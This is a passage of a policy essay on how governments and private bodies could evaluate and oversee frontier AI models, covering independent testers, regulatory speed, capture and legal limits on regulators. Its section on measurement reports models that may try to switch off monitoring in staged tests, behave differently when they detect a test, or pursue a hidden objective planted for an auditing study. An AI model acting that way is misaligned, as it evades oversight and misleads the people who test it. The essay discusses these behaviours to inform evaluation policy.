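Skilled people can evaluate advanced AI without a government's money or authority, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5. METR tested the model before release, and OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning and answered its questions about the model's training. In its August 2025 report, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer.

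That conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's answers, which METR couldn't check. Because METR had seen confidential information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to any other developer or report. Even so, a government using METR's report would be relying on a document that OpenAI could have blocked.

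The Council on Foreign Relations describes such access as typical. Companies grant it at their discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. A law requiring developers to give access to any government-approved tester could change that for METR as easily as for CAISI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes such a system, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in and assign an auditor to each job. The government could then draw on more expertise than it could employ. The proposal overstates its case in saying that safety claims still "rely entirely" on companies and the assessors they choose, given what Britain's institute does. Like Hadfield and Clark's licensing agency, the clearinghouse would still need its own technical staff.

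### No agreed measure

Even if Congress gave CAISI its British counterpart's budget and every developer opened its records, two excellent teams of testers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Council on Foreign Relations finds "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may mean little once the developer updates the model.

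METR, which does report its uncertainty, ran into the first problem in February 2026. It measures a model by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. It estimated about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 6 to 98 hours. The range was this wide because METR had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough, not because it lacked good testers. Hiring more testers would narrow the range only after they had built harder tasks.

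Hacking is one of the easier dangers to measure, because testers can build a practice network and see how far a model gets. Loss of control is much harder to measure, because it depends on both the model's skill at escaping oversight and how it would behave if it had a real opportunity to do so. Testers can measure the skill, but they have to judge the behaviour from staged situations. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring in two staged tests out of a thousand, one expert may see harmless confusion about the instructions, while another may see a reason to stop the release.

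A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. Rost compares six ways of overseeing AI, from rules on sentencing software to Britain's institute, and suggests that disclosure helps less as the systems become more capable than their overseers. Rost offers this pattern only as a hypothesis, because one person rated all six cases and the weaker results might reflect weak institutions instead of strong models.

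Access to a model's internals can help testers a little when the model may recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Testers can't do this through an ordinary chat window. Even with access to the internals, they couldn't trust the result unless they knew they had found all the relevant signals.

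Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, rare failures would be hard to rule out. When a model passes all of *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Passing a thousand tests is therefore consistent with almost three failures in every thousand uses, which would be far too many for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The model would have to pass about three million tests, without failing any, to bring the limit down to one in a million.

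People don't even agree on how to measure the automation of AI research. A developer could report how much of its code its models write, how many experiments they run, or how much faster its research has become. A model might write nearly all the code while people still choose all the experiments.

Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is no substitute for measuring it. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the result doesn't show how useful today's models are. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers didn't want to work without AI, which distorted the comparison.

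For these two dangers, better staff would bring an agency's knowledge closer to a company's, but both might still know too little. Someone would then have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

### Testing the testers

A blind trial could show how far governments are behind and why. Several public, non-profit and company teams would examine the same unreleased model, with the same time and computing power, and submit their findings before seeing anyone else's. The company teams would have to come from outside the group that built the model, or they would know the answers already. The organisers could train flaws into the model in advance to make sure there were right answers to find.

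In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. This suggests that access to weights and training data matters a great deal, but the trial covered only one model, and a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

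A larger trial could separate the effects of access and skill by giving some teams in each group the training records and others only the finished model. If public teams did as well as company teams with the same access, Congress should focus on creating a legal right to inspect. If public teams did worse even with full access, the case for an expert body would be stronger, at least until the government could recruit better people. If teams of the same kind disagreed with one another as much as they disagreed with other teams, neither hiring nor access would be the main obstacle.

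Planted flaws can't fully test the teams on loss of control, because nobody knows whether those flaws resemble real ones. The organisers could also ask each team to forecast what would go wrong in the six months after release, and how often, then score the forecasts against reported incidents. The trial would provide little evidence about disasters that have never happened, but it would give legislators their first direct estimate of *k*. It would take a few months' work by people whom governments and companies already employ.

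## How quickly each kind of body can act

Even testers who knew as much as the companies would be of little use if they finished after the developer had replaced the model. A body's speed depends on how long it takes to create the body, write a rule, decide a case, and revise a rule that newer models have made outdated. Supporters of an industry body say it could keep up with AI better than a regulator could, and hardly anyone expects an international agency to act quickly, but these claims don't distinguish between the four times.

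A body can be quick at one task and slow at another. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 9 within a day, but it had existed since 1958 and had decades of written standards to apply. The Commerce Department decided just as quickly in June, although it had no rule about jailbreaks to apply. The SAFE AI bill would allow emergency orders almost immediately but delay most of its other measures for 18 months.

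American regulators can be very slow to write rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012) that OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years.

### Six elapsed times

| Case | Clock | From | To | Time taken |
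|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Creating a body | Eisenhower's speech, 8 December 1953 | Statute in force, 29 July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Creating a body | Mandate, 26 August 2025 | First report, 1 July 2026 | 10 months |
| European standards for the AI Act | Writing a rule | Commission's request, May 2023 | First standard adopted, 12 July 2026 | 3 years 2 months |
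| EU Code of Practice | Writing a rule | Start of drafting, September 2024 | Publication, 10 July 2025 | 9 to 10 months |
| White House accord with six AI companies | Writing a rule | Signature, 29 September 2026 | First deadlines, 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Order against Fable and Mythos | Deciding a case | Warning reaches officials, 11 June 2026 | Order, 12 June 2026 | 1 day |

The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent most of their time drafting its statute. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, presented a draft in October 1956, according to the IAEA. That month 81 nations approved it unanimously, and it took effect nine months later (IAEA, 2016). By then 26 countries had ratified it (World Nuclear News, *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary*, 2017). But the agency's inspectors got most of their present rights only through the Non-Proliferation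 Treaty of 1968, so giving an agency power may take much longer than founding it.

The UN panel was quicker, although its mandate, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), required an open call for members and regional balance. More than 2,600 people applied for 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The panel first met on 3 March and published its first report four months later, so choosing the scientists took longer than producing the report. But the panel can't make rules or enforce them, so governments had less to fight over than they would with an inspectorate.

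The White House accord was quick for a similar reason. It is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it did not have to go through Congress. Officials and the companies agreed the first deadlines on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That left four weeks to hire an auditor. The accord mentions a possible law only tentatively, saying that "over time, it may make sense" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

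The June order was the fastest of the six, but lifting it took 18 days. A body may need weeks to judge whether halting a release was right, even if it can order the halt in a day.

### Europe's late standards

Apart from its frontier rules, the EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It leaves much of the technical detail to standards that two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write through a joint committee. According to Euronews (2025), the associations bring together the national standards bodies of 34 European countries.

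A finished standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission has reviewed it. If the Commission finds that the standard accurately reflects the Act, it can publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. A company can comply in another way, but it must show that its method is good enough.

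The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to a timeline published by the Council of the European Union. The Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so the committee spent 14 of its 23 months writing standards for a law that had not yet been published.

By April 2025 the target had moved to August, and CEN-CENELEC said the standards would not be ready until 2026. The Commission then set a new deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

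Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has followed the work closely, blames the size of the task, too few resources and an already tight timetable. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international standards. The committee also had to build consensus among one of the largest and most diverse memberships in the history of European standards. In a separate article, Smith writes that its hundreds of experts argued heatedly over working methods and who could take part.

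In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut. Normally, national members comment on a draft during the enquiry stage and later hold a formal vote. Under the shortcut, a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

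The first standard, on how a company should organise its work to comply with the Act, followed less than nine months later. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard was adopted about 15 months after the original deadline, and companies still needed the other standards.

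In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed postponing the law's high-risk duties by up to 16 months, which could move their start from August 2026 to December 2027. FoxxeLabs' *EU Council Approves 16-Month Extension for AI Act High-Risk System Rules* describes a mechanism that would hold back enforcement until the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available. This would protect companies from duties they don't yet know how to meet, but it would also let a private committee delay the law by failing to finish the standards.

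Europe's Code of Practice for frontier models comes from the same Act as the first standard but took less than a third as long. The Code was finished sooner because fewer people could delay it. Its appointed experts could decide on the wording themselves, while the standards committee needed its members to agree.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. The European committee had been working for more than two years when the index appeared, and published its first standard nine months later.

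The index measures paid work, so a higher score doesn't mean a model is proportionally more dangerous. As scores rise, tests and numerical thresholds go out of date much faster than a duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours, which makes as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one.

The less often testers update their tests, the further AI skills advance between updates. If a skill doubles every *d* months and testers update their tests every *T* months, the skill grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between updates. If the length of software task an agent can handle doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimates, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 between the quarterly updates that Hassabis suggests. With yearly updates, it would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8.

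International bodies tend to revise their founding rules slowly. World Nuclear News reports only three amendments to the IAEA's statute in 60 years, in 1963, 1973 and 1989. The agency can improve its inspection methods without amending the statute, but a treaty that fixed a computing threshold for AI would be hard to correct once the number was wrong. The UN panel's mandate is easier to revise, because the General Assembly can reconsider its terms at a review in 2027. The panel can also publish short briefs on urgent subjects between its annual reports.

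Reviewers also face pressure to decide cases quickly. An early draft of Trump's June executive order asked developers for 90 days of access before release, but the final version cut this to 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 five months after releasing Fable 5, so a 90-day review would have taken more than half of that time. A 30-day review is easier to fit between releases, but if a model starts behaving oddly in the third week, testers have little time to investigate.

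### What slowness buys

Much of the delay in government comes from steps that exist for good reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires federal agencies to give notice, take public comment and explain their reasoning when they make rules.

Advance notice alone would have reduced the damage in June. With a few weeks' warning, Anthropic might have built a way to check users' nationality and kept Fable running for Americans, though the French hospital would still have lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* has since advised developers to consider whether they need such controls.

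Comments might have exposed a mistake before the order took effect. Anthropic said on the day of the order that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. If the government had published the finding without any dangerous details, outside researchers could have checked in a few days whether other models could do the same.

Writing a general rule also makes favouritism harder. Anthropic argued that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Lutnick applied that standard in a letter to one company. If he had proposed it as a rule for the whole industry, Google and OpenAI would also have had reason to object, and he would have had to explain why he was willing to stop their models too.

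The same reasoning lies behind a coalition letter published on 9 September, in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies urged Trump to release the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and to develop it openly. A company that doesn't know the terms of the review can't tell whether officials are treating it like its rivals.

However, delay also harms people, and it usually benefits those who prefer the existing rules. A slow process isn't necessarily open, either. While the European standards committee was falling behind, an organisation questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and mix of experts, and later complained to the European Ombudsman.

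### Emergency powers

The usual remedy for slow rulemaking is to let officials act immediately in an emergency and justify themselves afterwards. OSHA is slow to set standards, but it can issue an emergency standard without first taking comments. To do so, it must show that workers face a "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary, and it is supposed to put a permanent standard in place within six months.

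Those limits can end protections while they are still needed. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health workers from Covid-19. It couldn't finish a permanent version in time and withdrew most of the standard in December, as a new wave of infections was spreading. But the limits also prevent an agency from using a crisis to avoid the ordinary process permanently.

The Fable order had no agreed trigger, as Anthropic noted afterwards. If the law had required evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers substantially more help than existing tools, officials might have had to look for better evidence or leave the model alone.

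The order also had no expiry date. Under a seven-day limit, Lutnick would have had to make a fresh case by 19 June, 12 days before Fable's users regained access. He might have persuaded a judge to extend the order while Anthropic improved its safeguards, but at least someone else would have seen the evidence. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the biggest lesson of the episode was the lack of a set process for government approval.

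An expiry date achieves little if the same official can keep renewing the order. For example, the law behind American export controls lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force by renewing a national emergency every year until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. The FRONTIER bill is stricter because it would require a new written finding for each renewal. Requiring a court's consent after the first renewal would be stricter still.

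Private bodies need the same limits. The slowdown that Hassabis wants his Standards Body to coordinate has neither a trigger nor an end date. A company that wanted to keep going could always argue that the danger wasn't serious enough yet, and the companies in the lead would have a reason to prolong a slowdown with no set end. CEN-CENELEC's shortcut has a clearer purpose and comes with a promise to begin work on a corrected version immediately after publication. But the promise includes no deadline for finishing, and until the new version is ready, companies can rely on a standard that may have the flaws its critics identified.

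Later review also assumes that officials can still undo the harm caused by waiting. They can order a company to switch off a model running on its servers, as Commerce did in June, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An emergency power over open models therefore has to work before release.

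## Who can capture or override the body

Developers and politicians would both have strong reasons to influence an official who held an emergency power to stop a model before release. A developer might want the official to spare its own model and delay a rival's, while a president might want to punish a company that had refused a military contract. Protecting a body from political pressure can expose it to industry pressure, because bodies independent of politicians often depend on the industry for money, staff and information.

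### How companies gain influence

FINRA's record shows how hard it can be to tell leniency from success. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* explains a rule that lets it make a brokerage set money aside in a restricted account if the firm has many more warning signs than others of similar size. Since June 2023, FINRA has also been able to label such a firm "restricted" in its public database. Rozen (2024) reported for the trade publication AdvisorHub that none of FINRA's nearly 3,400 members had the label by March 2024. According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that deserved it, based on customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms.

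SLCG often supplies expert witnesses to investors who sue brokerages, so it has an interest in finding bad ones. It also had to use its own criteria, because FINRA had not disclosed its threshold. And the absence of labels could mean the rule was working. In 2022 FINRA offered firms one chance to reduce their risk of restriction by dismissing brokers with bad records within 30 days, and some did. That may have protected their customers, though Financial Planning's *In FINRA's new crosshairs?* points out that brokers with a history of misconduct often move to another firm. FINRA wouldn't tell Rozen whether it had identified any restricted firms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the rule was deterring misconduct or FINRA was failing to apply it.

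Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. But the law requires brokerages to belong to FINRA, so they can't punish it by taking their fees elsewhere. The industry may influence FINRA more through its board than through its fees. Public governors outnumber industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest.

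Fees have a much clearer effect when the customer can leave. Credit rating agencies used to charge investors for bond ratings, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P switched. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were expected to bring high fees or came from weaker borrowers.

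By the 2000s, banks were turning mortgages into securities on a huge scale, and could approach several rating agencies before hiring the one that offered the best rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). The high ratings were partly honest errors, because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studied 916 bundles of debt and found that a leading agency often gave its top rating to more of a bundle than its own main model supported.

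The Council on Foreign Relations considers credit ratings the closest comparison to AI companies paying their own evaluators. The comparison best fits the auditors in the White House commitment.

Boeing gained influence over the FAA without paying for its inspections, because the FAA lets approved Boeing employees carry out many certification checks on its behalf while they remain on Boeing's payroll. The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change or understand what it meant. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Their deception kept information about the software out of pilots' manuals and training.

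The FAA had therefore delegated its judgement to Boeing employees and lacked the information to check what they told it. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the plane cites an internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA had perceived potential "undue pressure". That year, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and created penalties for managers who interfere with them.

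Even if Congress paid for all its work, CAISI could repeat the FAA's mistake by letting developers run the tests and send in the results. It would then depend on employees whose bosses wanted the model released. CAISI could reduce that risk by rerunning a sample of the tests, provided it could choose the sample and use the same version of the model.

The prospect of a job can influence inspectors too. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies they later joined, but not of the other companies they rated. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan and colleagues, 2015) found nearly the opposite among SEC lawyers. Those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps because it advertised their skill. A CAISI tester who hopes to work for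 Anthropic could go easy on its models, or could try to impress it by finding a flaw that everyone else had missed. A ban on joining a developer soon after leaving CAISI would remove the temptation but make hiring harder.

### Whether costly rules protect large developers

A company can also benefit from a regulator it doesn't control. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose inspections cost every AI developer $20 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on inspections, but one with $50 million would spend 40%.

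Europe's data protection law, which applies to small companies as well as large ones, had a similar effect at first. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside services, such as advertising and analytics, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

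Exempting smaller models removes most of this problem for startups. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require only developers that spend at least $10 billion over three years to hire an inspector. Inspections costing $20 million a year would add just 0.6% to the spending of a developer at that threshold. A startup would pay nothing, which would give it a small advantage over OpenAI.

The exemption helps a challenger less when the company is about to outgrow it. France used to impose many extra duties on companies once they reached 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found unusually many companies with just under 50 employees. An AI developer might similarly keep a training run just below a computing threshold. Congress could reduce this effect by adding duties gradually as a developer grows, as FRONTIER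 does.

Exempting small developers can also leave a dangerous model unregulated. If they can build models that match the best ones at hacking within months and with less computing power, the exemption will protect competition but leave hospitals more exposed to cyberattacks. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover these developers, but it would also shift some of the compliance costs back to the companies least able to afford them.

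Large developers could gain more from writing the tests than they lose by taking them. For example, Hassabis wants his Standards Body to check that models reason in words people can read. That may be a good safety rule, but it would disadvantage a competitor whose model reasons in some other form, even if the competitor had found another way to monitor it. Outsiders would need to know why the body chose a test to tell whether the test was meant to protect the public or Google.

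The largest companies disagree about regulation, however. When Mark Zuckerberg objected to an industry regulator, he reportedly appealed directly to President Trump. This suggests that a company has less need to influence an agency if it can persuade the president.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress long tried to protect some regulators from presidents by limiting the grounds for dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By law, a president could dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

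The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so the president must be free to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The ruling overturned what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal on the theory that they exercised no executive power.

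Roberts reasoned that the FTC is an executive body because it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies itself, and sues companies in federal court. A regulator that could set binding safety standards for AI or order a developer to withdraw a model would have similar powers, so Congress almost certainly couldn't protect the regulator's head from dismissal.

Roberts presents this as a form of accountability, writing that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." This is a serious objection to independent regulators, because voters can't remove a commissioner who blocks a useful model or lets a dangerous one through. Roberts also argues that shielding an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress.

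The Court left some protections alone:

- **The Federal Reserve.** In *Trump v. Cook*, a separate case decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Fed's governors by five votes to four, according to DLA Piper (2026). Roberts had described the Fed as heir to a distinct tradition that began with the early national banks. An AI regulator would have no such history to rely on.
- **Specialised courts.** The Court did not decide whether judges on bodies such as the Tax Court may keep their protection. If they may, Congress could perhaps give appeals over AI models to a similar court.
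- **Bodies without executive power.** Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform, which can simply help Congress to legislate. The Government Accountability Office already works this way, and the president cannot dismiss its head.

The last exception could matter most for AI. If Congress created an office that only tested frontier models, reported to lawmakers and warned the public, its director could probably remain independent of the president. If Congress also let the office block a model's release, the director would probably lose that independence.

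Gadinis slightly overstates the case in saying that every federal agency except the Fed now answers to the White House. The Court ruled only on the FTC, although similar removal protections at dozens of agencies now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The dissenting justices named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies at risk, according to DLA Piper. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor also warned about the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

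The ruling makes little difference to the three AI bills from December, because the president could already dismiss the Commerce Secretary, whose department would house the new regulator. But Congress can no longer expect to make the regulator independent by turning it into a commission.

Congress still has other ways to restrain a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a simple majority, for a commission to act. In a commission divided between the parties, the president's appointees would then need a vote from the other party. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) expects lawsuits over rules that require a balance between parties, so this protection may not last either.

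These rules can only stop a commission from acting. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left the board with too few members to decide cases for most of the year. If an AI commission had a veto like the one in FRONTIER, a president could disable the commission in the same way and let a dangerous model go on sale. If developers instead needed the commission's approval before selling a model, as under MONITOR, the same dismissal would keep safe models off the market.

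A president cannot dismiss California's regulators, but he can fight them in court. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress could also override those laws, so state regulation protects the public from a president only while Congress permits it.

### A president as the only guardrail

On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote on social media that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that this was the third time in three days he had rejected calls for AI safety regulation. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports that he also dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

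He is right that the government already has considerable power, as Anthropic learned in June. Roberts's opinion also contains a better version of Trump's argument, which is that voters should be able to hold one person responsible.

Elections are a weak check on a president's decision about a single AI model. Voters can judge the decision only if they know what it was and why the president made it, and the secrecy of the Fable order kept them from knowing. Voters also choose a president on many issues at once, and a second-term president can't be elected again because the Constitution bars a third term.

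Political intervention can still improve safety. On 12 March 2019, two days after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane, though many other countries had already done so. Trump announced the next day that it would be grounded. The FAA said new evidence had connected the two crashes, so Trump may not have overruled the agency. But he had to answer to frightened passengers, which gave him good reason to hurry an agency that had trusted Boeing for too long.

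In another case, a politician kept a restriction on a safe product. In December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled the head of the Food and Drug Administration, who wanted to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. In April 2013 a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The restriction ended that June, about 18 months after her decision.

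The judge could reach that conclusion because the agency had written down its scientific reasons before Sebelius intervened. CAISI's testers could publish their recommendation, with dangerous details removed, before the Commerce Secretary decided. The secretary could still disagree, but would have to explain why. A court would also need to act much faster than it did over Plan B, since AI companies can release several new models in 18 months.

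### What the law lets a private body decide

Gadinis hopes to escape presidential control by having a private board write the standards. The Constitution limits such delegation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal agree on working hours with miners and impose them on the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a new law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission approved or changed them. A private body may therefore help the government, provided a public agency has the final say.

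The Supreme Court applied this rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecoms companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private non-profit estimates how much the fund will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' payments. The justices upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the non-profit only advised the FCC, which kept the power to decide.

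FINRA has more power than that non-profit, and the courts have been less comfortable with how it punishes its members. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, FINRA tried to expel a brokerage through a fast procedure that could have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. The appeals court blocked only expulsion before SEC review. It did not stop the rest of the proceedings or decide whether FINRA as a whole was constitutional, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

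Courts have disagreed more openly about horse racing, where Congress lets a private authority write and enforce safety rules under the FTC's supervision. Two appeals courts upheld the arrangement, but a third ruled in 2024 that the authority had too much power to enforce the rules by itself. Three days after deciding *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

Congress could safely let a private AI body design tests, run them and recommend that a model stay off the market. A public agency should confirm the recommendation before it binds the developer. The agency would need enough technical staff to be able to disagree with the private body. Otherwise, its approval would be a formality and would invite another lawsuit.

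Together, these rulings create a problem for Gadinis. A private board can't give its own standards the force of law. It can rely on a federal agency to do so, but the president can probably dismiss the agency's leaders. If the board relies on persuasion alone, a developer can refuse to comply.

The private layer still helps, because a president can't dismiss FINRA's governors, even one who can dismiss the SEC's commissioners. The commissioners normally have to go through public rulemaking to change FINRA's rules. An AI board under similar supervision would at least make political interference slower and more visible.

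### OpenAI's board

Companies can also create their own checks, such as the board committees in the White House commitment. But OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows that directors can do little if nobody will carry out their decision.

A non-profit board then controlled OpenAI's commercial business and had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no public examples. The company's president, Greg Brockman, left the same day.

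Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, it offered jobs to him and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

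OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman and used it, but they lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. The directors also withheld their evidence, which gave employees little reason to take their side. Gadinis says the board "dissolved on contact" with Altman, but this description leaves out how it lost.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It found that they had lost trust in him, and that the dispute was not about product safety or the pace of development. A board with clear evidence that a model could help someone make a virus might have kept more of the staff on its side.

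When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit kept control, and a safety committee of the non-profit's board kept the power to halt a model's release. The committee would find that power hard to use if staff and investors strongly wanted the model on sale. An outside authority could help by requiring the company to report any objection from the committee and to hold the release until someone had reviewed the objection. The committee would then need enough evidence to persuade the reviewer, but it would not need the staff's support.

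### Who can put pressure on each body

Each kind of body depends on different people for its leaders and money. In the table, FINRA, ICANN and the IAEA are examples of three of the designs, and the government regulator is a Commerce Department office like those in the December bills.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders? | Who funds it? | Who can dismiss them? | Who can overrule it? | Who can sue it? |
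|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert body (FINRA)** | Member firms elect some governors; the board appoints others | Member firms | Its board, or the SEC for serious breaches | The SEC, then a court | Members can appeal to the SEC and a court, but can rarely win damages |
| **Government regulator (Commerce)** | The president, usually with the Senate's consent | Congress | The president | The president, Congress or a court | Developers and others its decisions harm |
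| **Licensed private inspector** | Its owners | Developers, directly or through a levy | Its owners; the licensing agency can also revoke its licence | The licensing agency | Its customers, and victims if the law allows |
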